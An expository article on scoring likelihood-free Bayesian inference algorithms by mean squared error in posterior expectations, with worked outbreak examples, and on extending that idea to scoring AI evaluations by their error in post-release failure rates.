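# Scoring Evaluation Methods by Error in the Quantity That Matters: Approximate Inference and AI Evaluation

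## What it means to score a method of estimation

A method of estimation is a procedure that uses data to approximate a number nobody can observe directly. Pollsters interview a thousand voters to estimate how millions will vote, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks to estimate how fast a disease spreads. Several methods can usually estimate the same number, so statisticians give each one a numerical score for how well it performs. The choice of score matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

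*Measuring the accuracy of likelihood-free inference* (Forrow and Baker, 2021) argues for scoring a family of simulation-based algorithms in Bayesian statistics by their error in the averages that users want from them, rather than by convenient indicators such as the share of simulations an algorithm keeps. A similar choice arises for AI evaluations, the tests that developers and governments use as evidence about how a system will behave after release. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. It is an open question whether people should also judge these evaluations by their error in the quantity that a decision depends on. Forrow and Baker do not discuss AI evaluation, so extending their argument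 to it is an analogy that needs testing.

### Target quantity, estimate and score

The target quantity is the number we want to know. An estimate is the number a method returns on one occasion, while a score rates the method across all the occasions on which someone might use it. With a thermometer, the patient's actual temperature is the target quantity and a reading of 38.2 degrees is an estimate. If the manufacturer finds that thermometers of this make are typically off by 0.2 degrees, that figure is a score.

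People often cannot obtain the target quantity, or the error in it, so they use a proxy, which is a number that is easier to obtain. A proxy may track the error closely or hardly at all, and it is impossible to tell which from its value alone.

Statisticians call the target an "estimand" and the score a "performance measure". *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) uses these terms and reviews 100 articles from a medical statistics journal that used simulation to test methods. Of the 64 that aimed to estimate some quantity, 13 never stated what the quantity was.

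### A small example

Bayesian inference is a way of revising probabilities using data. Suppose a town faces an outbreak that is either fast-spreading or slow-spreading. Before any test results arrive, officials consider the two equally likely, so each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of getting exactly the observed results if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose the likelihood of the first week's results is 0.3 for the fast outbreak and 0.05 for the slow one, the values in an abstract two-hypothesis test case that Forrow and Baker use.

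To apply Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior by the likelihood, which gives 0.15 for the fast outbreak and 0.025 for the slow one. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.175, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. The posterior is 6/7 (about 0.857) for fast and 1/7 (about 0.143) for slow.

The officials want the posterior so they can decide how many hospital beds to reserve. If a fast outbreak needs 140 beds and a slow one needs 70, the average weighted by the posterior is 6/7 × 140 + 1/7 × 70 = 130. This is a posterior expectation, meaning the average of some function of the unknown, weighted by the probabilities given the data. Here the function is the number of beds needed, but it could be almost any function. The probability that the outbreak is fast is also a posterior expectation, of a function that equals 1 if the outbreak is fast and 0 otherwise.

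The outbreak will need either 140 beds or 70, and 130 is the posterior expectation implied by the prior and the data. An algorithm that returns 130 has made no mistake, even if the officials end up ten beds short. An algorithm's error in a posterior expectation is therefore an error of computation, separate from any error in the model of the outbreak.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Now suppose the officials cannot do this sum and must rely on a computer method that gives a slightly different answer each time it runs. Method A's estimates average 130, with a standard deviation of 10. Method B's estimates average 136, with a standard deviation of 6.

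Bias is the average estimate minus the truth. It is 0 for A and 6 for B. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, which is 100 for A and 36 for B. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between estimate and truth, and it always equals squared bias plus variance. It is 0 + 100 = 100 for A and 36 + 36 = 72 for B. Scoring the two methods on bias alone would favor A, but B is better by MSE even though it overestimates on average.

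Neither bias nor variance is enough to judge a method on its own. Morris and colleagues point out that halving every estimate reduces the variance without improving anything. They also show that which method has the lower MSE can depend on the amount of data. In their hypothetical comparison, a precise method with a fixed bias has a lower MSE than an unbiased but noisy one on datasets of fewer than 60 observations. On larger datasets the unbiased method does better, because the noise shrinks as data accumulate but the bias doesn't. So a score describes a method under particular conditions and may not carry over to others.

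Computing bias or MSE requires knowing the true value. Statisticians usually use simulation, where they pick a true value, generate many artificial datasets from it, apply the method to each and compare the answers with the value they picked. The resulting score is itself an estimate because the number of repetitions is finite. Of the 100 articles reviewed by Morris and colleagues, 93 did not mention this uncertainty.

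### Inference by simulation

The likelihood for a real epidemic may be impossible to calculate because, as Forrow and Baker explain, one might have to add up the probabilities of every possible configuration of asymptomatic and unconfirmed cases. Simulating an epidemic is much easier. Likelihood-free inference is Bayesian inference for models that people can simulate but whose likelihood they cannot compute. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes applications in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience.

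The simplest version is rejection sampling:

1. Draw a value of the unknown parameter from the prior. In the example, toss a fair coin to choose "fast" or "slow".
2. Run the simulator with that value.
3. Keep the value if the simulated data match the observed data, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat many times, then average the function of interest over the values kept.

In 1,000 runs, about 500 will use the fast outbreak, and 30% of those, or 150, will reproduce the observed test results. Of the 500 slow runs, 5%, or 25, will do so. The fast outbreak therefore accounts for 150 of the 175 values kept, or 6/7, which is the probability Bayes' theorem gives. The procedure works because the probability that a simulation matches the data equals the likelihood. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) explains that the random match or mismatch replaces a calculation that nobody can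 carry out.

An actual run will deviate a little. If it kept 147 fast and 28 slow values, the estimate would be 128.8 beds, while the target would still be 130. Forrow and Baker note that rejection sampling has no bias and that its variance equals the posterior variance of the function divided by the number of values kept. The posterior variance of the bed count is 600, so with 175 values kept the MSE is about 3.4, a typical miss of just under two beds.

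Exact matches are practical only with simple data. Deistler and colleagues use the example of inferring the angle of a throw from the distance a ball travelled. Distance is continuous, so no simulated throw will land at exactly 13 metres, and the user has to accept any throw that lands within some tolerance of it. A small tolerance gives an accurate posterior but keeps very few simulations. Widening it raises the acceptance rate, which is the share of draws that the algorithm keeps, but makes the posterior less accurate.

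Importance sampling changes the first step. The user draws from a more convenient distribution than the prior and corrects for this afterwards with weights. Each value kept receives a weight equal to its prior probability divided by the probability with which the user drew it. If the user draws the fast outbreak only 20% of the time, a fast value has weight 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and a slow value has weight 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The table shows the expected numbers from 1,000 simulations under each scheme.

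| Scheme and hypothesis | Simulations | Kept | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, fast | 500 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Rejection sampling, slow | 500 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Importance sampling, fast | 200 | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |
| Importance sampling, slow | 800 | 40 | 0.625 | 25 |

The weighted totals agree, so both schemes give an estimate of 130 beds, although importance sampling kept 100 values and rejection sampling kept 175. Importance sampling is therefore worse by acceptance rate, but comparing the schemes by MSE requires knowing how far each one's estimates scatter around 130.

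### An AI evaluation as an estimator

An AI evaluation fits the same description. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has terms for the parts of such an evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. The pass rate is the share of test items on which the model meets the grader's criterion.

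Suppose a retailer wants to know how often a customer-service model will give wrong advice about refunds once it is in use. That frequency is the target quantity. The retailer runs the model on 500 test questions, and a grader passes 485 of the answers. The retailer estimates from this 97% pass rate that about 3% of real answers will be wrong, and this estimate, like any other, has an error.

Part of that error is chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The pass rate estimates the average over that population. For pass-or-fail marks, its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of questions. For the retailer, this is about 0.8 percentage points. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with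 many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the one that assumes independence.

Evaluators have been slow to treat results this way. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, re-analysed a public leaderboard of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

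Another part of the error, unrelated to sample size, comes from uncertainty about what the pass rate estimates. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, the US standards institute NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without saying which they mean. Neither measures how often real customers get wrong advice, since they may ask quite different questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score can support conclusions beyond its own dataset and learning problem only with additional assumptions, which researchers should state and defend. Graders also introduce error. Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written although it had found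 a better solution for the user.

### Scoring a model and scoring an evaluation method

The retailer's 97%, usually called the model's score, is an estimate of how the model will perform after release. It doesn't measure how good the test was. To measure that, someone would have to compare the predicted 3% with the actual rate of wrong advice after release, and repeat the comparison for other models and releases. The model's result can't replace this comparison, because a weak model can fail an excellent evaluation or pass a worthless one. The dispute is about how to score evaluations, and model rankings are relevant only as something evaluations produce.

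An experiment by Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, contains both kinds of scoring. They drew samples of 2,000 from census data on 20,640 California districts and used them to train two models to predict house prices, a linear regression and a decision tree. Since they had the full data, they could score the models by their actual performance. The typical error was about $200,000 for the linear regression and $74,000 for the decision tree.

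Binette and Reiter then estimated the same errors using only the sample, as an analyst would have to. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, a common method that leaves out each example in turn, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on the one left out. Across 50,000 repetitions, the estimates had almost no bias. The linear model's estimated mean squared error averaged 4.00 against a true average of 4.02, and for the tree both averages were 0.553. Yet the method favoured the worse model in 75.3% of the repetitions, which is a very bad score for an evaluation method if the analyst has to choose between the two models.

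Both results can be true because an average can differ from what happens in most runs. When Binette and Reiter took each model type's average error as the truth, cross-validation still chose the wrong model in 66% of repetitions. In all of those repetitions it rated the linear model ahead of the tree, so a minority of very high estimates must have pulled the linear model's average back up to 4.00. An evaluation method can therefore look nearly perfect by one score and useless by another. Here the problem showed up in the rate of wrong choices, the score closest to the decision.

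Some researchers already build evaluation methods with such a score in mind. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to predict how well a new model will perform on unlabelled data. Its first objective is to minimise the absolute gap between predicted and true performance, so an accurate prediction scores well whether the new model performs well or badly.

### The question in dispute

An evaluation of AI capability or risk can be scored by its error in the quantity a decision depends on, such as the rate of a failure after release. Work on inference algorithms suggests an answer to whether people should score evaluations this way or can rely on pass rates and other proxies, but that work has advantages that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The prior, statistical model and data together determine a posterior expectation exactly, and in small problems a researcher can calculate it and check an algorithm's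 estimate against it. A failure rate after release depends on who uses the AI model, what they ask of it and what people agree to count as a failure. The developer may not learn this rate until months after the decision, or may never learn it.

Importance sampling can correct a lopsided sample because the user knows both the prior and the distribution that produced the draws. A test designer who deliberately writes hard or dangerous questions also produces a lopsided sample, but rarely knows how often each kind of question will come up in use, and so can't calculate the weights needed to correct it. Unlike the score for an inference algorithm, which covers only errors of computation, a score for an AI evaluation would have to cover errors about the world.

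These differences might invalidate the analogy, or they might only make the score harder to compute. A defender of pass rates can agree that error in the target quantity is what ultimately matters, and still object that a score nobody can compute before release doesn't much help anyone decide whether to release.

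## The case for scoring inference algorithms by error in posterior expectations

Even in likelihood-free inference, where the target quantity is exactly defined, researchers don't agree on how to score the algorithms. Forrow and Baker list twelve evaluation methods in use, from the acceptance rate to plots that readers compare by eye, and note that it is often unclear how good performance on one relates to performance on another. Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* that algorithms were difficult to compare because the field had no public benchmark with appropriate performance metrics.

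Forrow and Baker favor the MSE in posterior expectations, arguing that it captures what users want to know and that several popular alternatives approximate it only under special conditions.

### Defining the score

The user begins by choosing a function f of the unknown parameters, such as the number of hospital beds an outbreak will need. For a single run of the algorithm, the discrepancy is the squared gap between the average of f under the approximate posterior and its average under the true one. The score is the expected discrepancy:

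score = E[(approximate posterior average of f − true posterior average of f)²]

The two averages inside the brackets are over parameter values, while the outer expectation is over the answers the algorithm might give if rerun on the same data. The rejection-sampling run that returned 128.8 beds instead of 130 has a discrepancy of 1.44, and averaging the discrepancy over many runs gives the MSE of about 3.4.

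Most of what people report about a posterior has this form. The table includes a credible interval, which is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability.

| What the user wants | Function to average | Value in the outbreak example |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Beds needed | 130 |
| Probability of a model | 1 if the outbreak is fast, otherwise 0 | 6/7 |
| Posterior variance | Beds needed, and beds needed squared | 17,500 − 130² = 600 |
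| Probability that a credible interval covers | 1 if the number of beds is between 100 and 150, otherwise 0 | 6/7 |

Computing a variance requires the expectations of two functions, so f can also be a list of functions, and the discrepancy is then the sum of their squared errors. That sum depends on the units, so a user who cares about both a number of beds and a probability has to decide how much weight to give each.

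Barber, Voss and Webster (2015) had already used this score to study rejection sampling in *The rate of convergence for approximate Bayesian computation*, with a similar list of functions. Forrow and Baker add the argument that it should be the general standard. One reason to focus on expectations is that Bayesian modelling usually ends in a decision or a prediction, both of which take the form of a posterior expectation, as *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) points out. The case for squaring the error is weaker, since Forrow and Baker say they chose it for analytical convenience.

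### One function or many

A perfect score on one function doesn't mean that the whole posterior is right. An algorithm that always answered "130 beds, with certainty" would have no error in the mean, but it would hide the fact that the outbreak will need either 140 beds or 70. One remedy is to check many functions at once and report the worst result. Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. For a class of functions F, it is

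distance = supremum over f in F of |approximate average of f − true average of f|

where the supremum is the largest gap that any function in the class reaches or approaches. Different classes give different distances:

- Total variation distance uses all functions with values between −1 and 1.
- Wasserstein distance uses functions whose value never changes faster than their input does.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which for common choices is a set of smooth functions of limited size.

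In the run that gave 128.8 beds, the estimated probability of a fast outbreak was 0.840, while the true value was 0.857. Under total variation, the function with the largest error equals 1 for a fast outbreak and −1 for a slow one, and its averages under the estimated and true probabilities differ by about 0.034.

Forrow and Baker see integral probability metrics as support for their score. Such a metric is the supremum of the errors for the individual functions in a class, so it is small exactly when the error is small for every function in that class. They still prefer to work with single functions, partly because the supremum is hard to handle in calculations.

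They also object that a rich class of functions sets too strict a standard. Suppose an algorithm approximates a continuous posterior over D parameters with N samples. The total variation distance stays at its maximum however large N is, because the true posterior gives the sampled points zero probability. The Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), while the error in the expectation of any particular f shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2). With ten parameters, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many samples for a single function, but ten billion times as many for the Wasserstein distance. The rates match for two parameters, so the difference only becomes serious in higher dimensions. The objection doesn't apply to MMD, which also converges at the N^(−1/2) rate and which Forrow and Baker call a promising candidate for further analysis.

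Their last reason is that considering functions one at a time shows which averages an algorithm estimates well or badly, so the user can concentrate simulations on the averages that matter. How much this helps depends on how the choice of simulations affects the error.

### Deriving the best allocation

Forrow and Baker work this out for a parameter with a fixed number of possible values. Value i has prior probability πᵢ and likelihood pᵢ, and the function of interest equals fᵢ there. The user runs nᵢ simulations with that value, out of a total of N. The share of them that match the observed data, p̂ᵢ, is an estimate of the likelihood. Putting these estimates into Bayes' theorem gives a ratio:

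estimate = R/S, where R = Σ πᵢ p̂ᵢ fᵢ and S = Σ πᵢ p̂ᵢ

If 150 of 500 fast simulations and 25 of 500 slow ones match, then R is 22.75, S is 0.175, and the estimate is 130 beds.

R and S are each unbiased, but the noise in S makes the ratio awkward to analyse. The delta method deals with this by approximating the ratio with a straight line near the true values. Let μ be the true posterior average of f and Z the true value of S, which is the overall probability of a match when the user draws from the prior. The error is exactly (R − μS)/S. When there are many simulations, S is close to Z, and so

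error ≈ (R − μS)/Z = (1/Z) Σ πᵢ p̂ᵢ (fᵢ − μ)

This is a sum of independent terms, and the only random part of each is p̂ᵢ. A simulation either matches or doesn't, so p̂ᵢ has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ, the square of the standard error that applies to a pass rate. Adding up the terms gives the central formula:

variance ≈ (1/Z²) Σ πᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(fᵢ − μ)² / nᵢ

The ratio is slightly biased, but its squared bias shrinks like 1/N² while its variance shrinks like 1/N, so for large N the MSE is almost entirely variance.

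It remains to choose the nᵢ for a fixed N. Each term has the form αᵢ/nᵢ, where αᵢ collects everything the user can't control. One more simulation with value i lowers the error by about αᵢ/nᵢ². If that figure is higher for one value than for another, moving a simulation between them reduces the total error, so at the optimum it is the same for all values. This makes nᵢ proportional to the square root of αᵢ:

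nᵢ ∝ πᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) × |fᵢ − μ|

The prior πᵢ appears because Bayes' theorem multiplies each likelihood by it, so an error in the likelihood of an implausible value hardly changes the answer. The square root is the standard deviation of a single match-or-miss result. It is largest when pᵢ is 0.5 and zero when a value always matches or never does, in which case a few simulations are enough to estimate the likelihood. The last factor, |fᵢ − μ|, is the distance between fᵢ and the overall average μ. Changing the weight of a value with fᵢ equal to μ would not change the average, so there is no benefit in learning its likelihood precisely.

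Forrow and Baker checked the variance formula on their two-hypothesis case by running 1,000 trials at each setting. With 100 simulations per trial, the formula had the right scale and shape, but it was less accurate when the first hypothesis received under a fifth of the simulations and was likely to produce fewer than ten matches. With 1,000 simulations per trial, the remaining bias and higher-order terms were negligible.

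### Why the less supported value needs more simulations

When there are only two parameter values, the prior and f both drop out of the rule. The average μ lies between f₁ and f₂, and its distance from f₁ is proportional to the posterior probability of value 2, which is in turn proportional to π₂p₂. Substituting this into the rule, and doing the same for the other value, leaves

n₁/n₂ = √(p₂(1 − p₁)) / √(p₁(1 − p₂))

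Raising p₁ always lowers n₁. The posterior here depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so its accuracy depends on the percentage error in each. For the same number of simulations, the value with the lower likelihood yields fewer matches and a larger percentage error, so the user runs more simulations for that value to compensate.

For the outbreak, with likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.05, the best split of 1,000 simulations is about 260 fast and 740 slow. The officials should therefore use most of their computing time on the scenario they think is less likely. The same split would be best if they had started 99% sure that the outbreak was slow, because the rule depends only on the likelihoods. The table applies Forrow and Baker's variance formulas to the number of beds.

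| How the user picks 1,000 parameter values | Fast | Slow | Approximate MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the posterior | about 857 | about 143 | 10.6 |
| Random draws from the prior | about 500 | about 500 | 3.4 |
| Exactly half each | 500 | 500 | 3.1 |
| Best fixed split | 260 | 740 | 2.5 |

The best split keeps only about 115 simulations and the even split keeps 175, yet the best split has the lower error.

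Drawing from the posterior does badly, even though many algorithms try to approximate it as closely as they can. Only about seven slow simulations would match, and each would carry six times the weight of a fast one, so every extra match would change the estimate substantially. In general, the variance under posterior sampling depends on the prior average of (f − μ)², which is 1,850 in the example, while the variance under prior sampling depends on the posterior average, which is 600. Posterior sampling is worse when the prior puts more probability far from μ than the posterior does, which is usually the case.

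Two earlier works support the same conclusion. According to *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, methods that ignore f give suboptimal estimates even if their proposals match the true posterior perfectly. Li and Fearnhead (2015), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Approximate Bayesian Computation Estimators*, proved that proposing parameters from either the prior or the approximate posterior becomes inefficient as the amount of observed data grows. Parameters drawn from the prior almost never produce simulated data that match the observed data. Draws from the approximate posterior produce matches often enough, but their weights become increasingly uneven.

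With three or more values, the best allocation does depend on f. Suppose the town adds a medium outbreak that needs 105 beds. The three outbreaks have equal priors, and their likelihoods are 0.3 for fast, 0.15 for medium and 0.05 for slow. To estimate the number of beds, the officials should give the medium outbreak 24% of the simulations and the slow one 45%. To estimate the probability that the outbreak is medium, they should give the medium outbreak 55% and the slow one 14%. If they used the second allocation to estimate beds, the MSE would be about 80% higher than with the first. So an algorithm that is close to optimal for one question can be wasteful for another, and a single score that leaves out f can't show this.

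### Using the rule without knowing the answer

The rule is circular, because it requires the likelihoods and the posterior average that the user is trying to find. Forrow and Baker therefore work in rounds. They start from the prior, estimate the unknown quantities from the simulations so far, and use those estimates to allocate the next round. They also give every parameter value a minimum number of simulations, roughly the square root of the total, so that an early mistake can't eliminate a value. In a test with ten parameter values and 16 rounds, this method did no better than sampling from the prior when the budget was small, but with larger budgets its error matched that of the true optimal allocation.

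Putting the same estimates into the variance formula gives an approximate score without access to the true posterior. In the ten-value test, the average of these estimated scores roughly matched the actual MSE. Individual runs varied considerably, and Forrow and Baker warn that the estimate is trustworthy only if the posterior approximation is already good. If the algorithm has missed an important region of parameters, the estimate of its error will be too low.

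### What the result assumes

The formulas hold in the limit of many simulations for each parameter value, which is impossible to reach for a continuous parameter because it has infinitely many values. For values drawn independently, Forrow and Baker derive a similar rule that makes the sampling density proportional to prior × √likelihood × |f − μ|. They describe the continuous case through examples and leave a rigorous treatment to others. An algorithm's accuracy also depends on how it computes the estimate from the simulations. In one example, the parameter lies between 0 and 1 and its likelihood equals its value. Switching from a weighted average to an estimate that smooths the likelihood across neighbouring values reduced the error about as much as improving the choice of simulations did.

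The derivation also assumes that only simulation takes significant time and that every simulation takes equally long. The second assumption is far from true in some epidemic models. In *Cost-aware simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one in which some parameter values take up to ten times as long to simulate as others, because faster-spreading disease takes longer to compute. By the same balancing argument, if a simulation with value i takes time cᵢ, the best nᵢ is proportional to √(αᵢ/cᵢ). If fast outbreaks take ten times as long to simulate as slow ones, their best share of the simulations falls from 26% to 10%.

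Prescott, Warne and Baker (2021) treat computing time more generally in *Efficient Multifidelity Likelihood-Free Bayesian Inference with Adaptive Computational Resource Allocation*. They measure the MSE in a chosen posterior expectation for a given amount of computation, and ask how often a user with a fast approximate simulator should run a slow accurate one as a check. The best frequency rises with |f − μ| and with the typical disagreement between the simulators, and falls with the square root of the accurate simulator's run time. The score therefore still applies when run times differ, although the best allocation of computation changes.

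Another assumption is that simulations have a nonzero probability of matching the data. With continuous data this requires a tolerance, so the formula measures error relative to the posterior given a near match and leaves out the gap between that posterior and the exact one. Barber and colleagues show that, in rejection sampling, halving the tolerance cuts the bias to about a quarter but multiplies the computing needed for each accepted simulation by 2^q, where q is the number of data summaries that have to match. Even with the best choice of tolerance, the MSE falls only in proportion to C^(−4/(q+4)), where C is the total amount of computing. With four summaries, a tenfold reduction in MSE takes 100 times as much computing, whereas ordinary unbiased sampling would need ten times as much.

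Finally, the user wants the posterior for one observed dataset. Many newer methods train a neural network on simulations from across the prior to return a posterior for any dataset. Forrow and Baker say that the best simulations for this purpose are unknown, though sampling from the prior is intuitively plausible. Methods trained this way can also be scored by other measures. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) examines the bias of the posterior mean and coverage, the share of repeated datasets for which a credible interval contains the true parameter. In a model of impurities in steel with 1,000 observations, the 80% intervals contained the true parameter 97% of the time after training on 1,000 simulated datasets, and 80% of the time after training on a million. This coverage shows that the first intervals were too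 wide, but it is an average over many datasets and can't give the error for the user's own dataset.

### Later work

The 2021 argument seems to have drawn little direct response, and researchers still use scores that don't involve f. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026) describes a criterion for allocating repeated simulations that sums the variance of the unnormalised posterior (prior times likelihood, before dividing by the total) over all parameter values. Forrow and Baker had criticised this kind of score for ignoring errors in the total. The criterion also has no counterpart to the factor |fᵢ − μ|, so it selects the same simulations whichever average the user wants.

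Bharti and colleagues considered a sampling distribution tailored to f but decided against it. They note that for a known f the distribution with the lowest variance is proportional to |f − μ| times the target density, but their method requires one that favours fast simulations. To choose among such distributions, they multiply the expected saving in simulation time by the effective sample size, a measure they find attractive because it doesn't depend on f. They then judge most of the resulting posteriors by MMD. On the epidemic model whose simulation times vary tenfold, their strongest penalty on slow simulations saved 85% of the simulation time, while the average squared MMD rose from 0.03 to 0.07, which they regard as a slight loss of accuracy. The MMD figure doesn't show whether the estimate of hospital beds was among the averages that got worse, which an official planning beds would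 need to know.

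## When acceptance rate, effective sample size and divergences agree with that error

Few users know the true posterior, so most judge an algorithm by a proxy for its error. Forrow and Baker show that several common proxies follow from the MSE, each under some simplifying condition called its limiting regime. A proxy agrees with the MSE in that regime but may rank a worse algorithm first outside it.

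### Acceptance rate

Rejection sampling keeps independent, equally weighted draws from the posterior, so a run that keeps twice as many draws has half the MSE for any f.

A very low acceptance rate is a bad sign for more elaborate algorithms too, since a run that accepts no draws gives no estimate. Fearnhead (2017), in *Asymptotics of ABC*, calls the acceptance probability the "key limiting factor" in the sampling error of such algorithms. A sampler that learns from earlier rounds where to draw can keep its acceptance rate steady as the observed data grow, but Fearnhead adds that the weights must also be well behaved.

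Importance sampling shows why this condition matters. Li and Fearnhead split the variance of an estimate from N simulations into two factors:

variance ≈ V / (N × acceptance rate)

Here V is the variance per value kept, which depends on f and on how uneven the weights are. In rejection sampling, V is the posterior variance of f, which is 600 for the outbreak. If the officials draw from the posterior instead, the acceptance rate rises from 17.5% to 26.4%, but the uneven weights raise V to about 2,800, so with 1,000 simulations the MSE goes up from 3.4 to 10.6.

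To maximise the acceptance rate, the officials would simulate only fast outbreaks. They would keep 30% of the runs and conclude that the town needs 140 beds, and running more simulations would not correct the answer.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is an attempt to fix this by taking the weights into account. For draws with weights w, it is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size (ESS) is k if k draws have equal weights and the rest have weight zero, and it is close to 1 if one draw has nearly all the weight. In rejection sampling, the ESS equals the number of values kept, so it tracks the MSE for the same reason that the acceptance rate does.

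The earlier importance sampling scheme has a lower MSE than rejection sampling, 3.1 compared with 3.4, even though its ESS is less than half as large. The scheme kept 60 fast values with weight 2.5 and 40 slow ones with weight 0.625. The weights sum to 175 and their squares to about 391, which gives an ESS of 78, while rejection sampling has an ESS of 175.

To see how this can happen, it helps to know where the formula comes from. The ESS is supposed to be the number of independent draws from the posterior itself that would give an equally accurate estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and fill in the missing steps. Let W be the weight of a draw, scaled to average 1 over all simulations, where rejected draws have weight zero. In outline, the derivation runs as follows:

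1. The variance of the weighted estimate is approximately 1/N times the posterior average of W(f − μ)².
2. Replace the average of this product with the product of two averages, the posterior average of W and the posterior average of (f − μ)². The second of these is the posterior variance of f.
3. Compare the result with the variance from direct draws, which is also proportional to the posterior variance of f. That factor cancels, and f disappears from the formula.
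4. Estimate what is left, N divided by the posterior average of W, from the weights in the sample. This gives (Σw)²/Σw².

The second step drops the posterior covariance between the weight W and the squared distance (f − μ)². This covariance is zero if all the weights are equal or if |f − μ| is the same everywhere. For a single function, the second condition means that f takes two values, each with posterior probability one half. An example is the function that equals 1 inside a 50% credible interval and 0 outside it. Forrow and Baker know of no argument that the covariance is small in general.

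In the importance sampling scheme, the slow outbreaks are far from the average of 130 beds and have low weights, so the covariance is negative and the ESS understates the accuracy. When the officials draw from the posterior, the slow outbreaks have high weights, and the ESS overstates the accuracy. The ESS is then about 175, the same as for rejection sampling, although the MSE is three times as high. With many simulations, the ESS is N times the overall probability of a match whether the officials draw from the prior or the posterior, so they can never use it to tell the two schemes apart.

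Elvira and colleagues found that the ESS formula errs in both directions even in the simple problem of estimating the mean of a standard normal distribution. When they drew from a normal distribution with the wrong mean, the formula overstated the true ESS, and the gap grew as the two means moved apart. When they drew from one with the right mean but a larger standard deviation, up to 2.5 times the target's, the weighted draws were worth more than the same number of direct draws. The formula can't show this because its maximum is N, so a low ESS doesn't prove that the sampling has failed.

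A high ESS does limit the error for bounded functions. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove in *Importance Sampling* that, with many draws, the MSE for any function with values between −1 and 1 is at most about 4/ESS. Rescaled to the number of beds, an ESS of 175 means an MSE of at most about 28. The actual MSEs, 3.4 and 10.6, are both well below 28, so the officials can't use this guarantee to tell which scheme is better. For functions without a known bound, such as the mean of a parameter that can take any value, the guarantee requires further assumptions about the weights.

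*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) acknowledges that leaving out f may cause a substantial error, but recommends the ESS as a generic measure for users interested in many different functions. A user interested in only one function has less reason to leave it out. Elvira and colleagues point out that users can also estimate the terms that involve f from the same draws.

### Divergences

Another family of scores compares the approximate posterior with the true one as a whole. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q̂ is the approximate probability of a parameter value and q the true one, then

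KL = Σ q̂ log(q̂/q)

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It seems not to involve any f, but Forrow and Baker show that this is misleading when the approximation is good. They expand the formula around q̂/q = 1. The first-order terms cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to one, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ (q̂ − q)² / q

This is a sum of squared errors in the posterior expectations of indicator functions, one for each parameter value. Each squared error is divided by the value's posterior probability, so an error of a given size counts more at an unlikely value than at a likely one. The same result holds for other divergences with a smooth formula, and for KL with q̂ and q swapped.

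In the rejection-sampling run that put the probability of a fast outbreak at 0.840 instead of 0.857, the KL divergence is 0.00116 and the approximation gives 0.00120. With only two hypotheses, an error in one probability is an equal and opposite error in the other, so the approximate KL is a constant times the squared error in the number of beds. Either score therefore leads to the same choice of simulations. In Forrow and Baker's trials, the match was excellent with 1,000 simulations per trial, but a small difference was visible with 100.

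The approximation fails when q̂ is far from q. If a run keeps no slow outbreaks, it gives fast outbreaks a probability of 1. The KL divergence is then 0.154, almost twice the approximate value of 0.083, and it is infinite if q̂ and q are swapped.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee small errors in the posterior mean or variance. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) note that when a simple distribution is fitted to the posterior by minimising a divergence, the KL divergence can easily be anywhere from 1 to nearly 500 in practice. They construct pairs of distributions with a KL divergence below 0.9 whose means are arbitrarily many posterior standard deviations apart. In another construction, the KL divergence is below 0.12, but the true variance exceeds the approximate one by an arbitrarily large factor.

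The second construction approximates a heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one. Far out in the tails, the normal distribution has almost no probability, so q̂/q is close to zero and the expansion doesn't apply. The discrepancy there adds little to the KL divergence, which weights each region by q̂, but the variance weights it by squared distance, which is very large.

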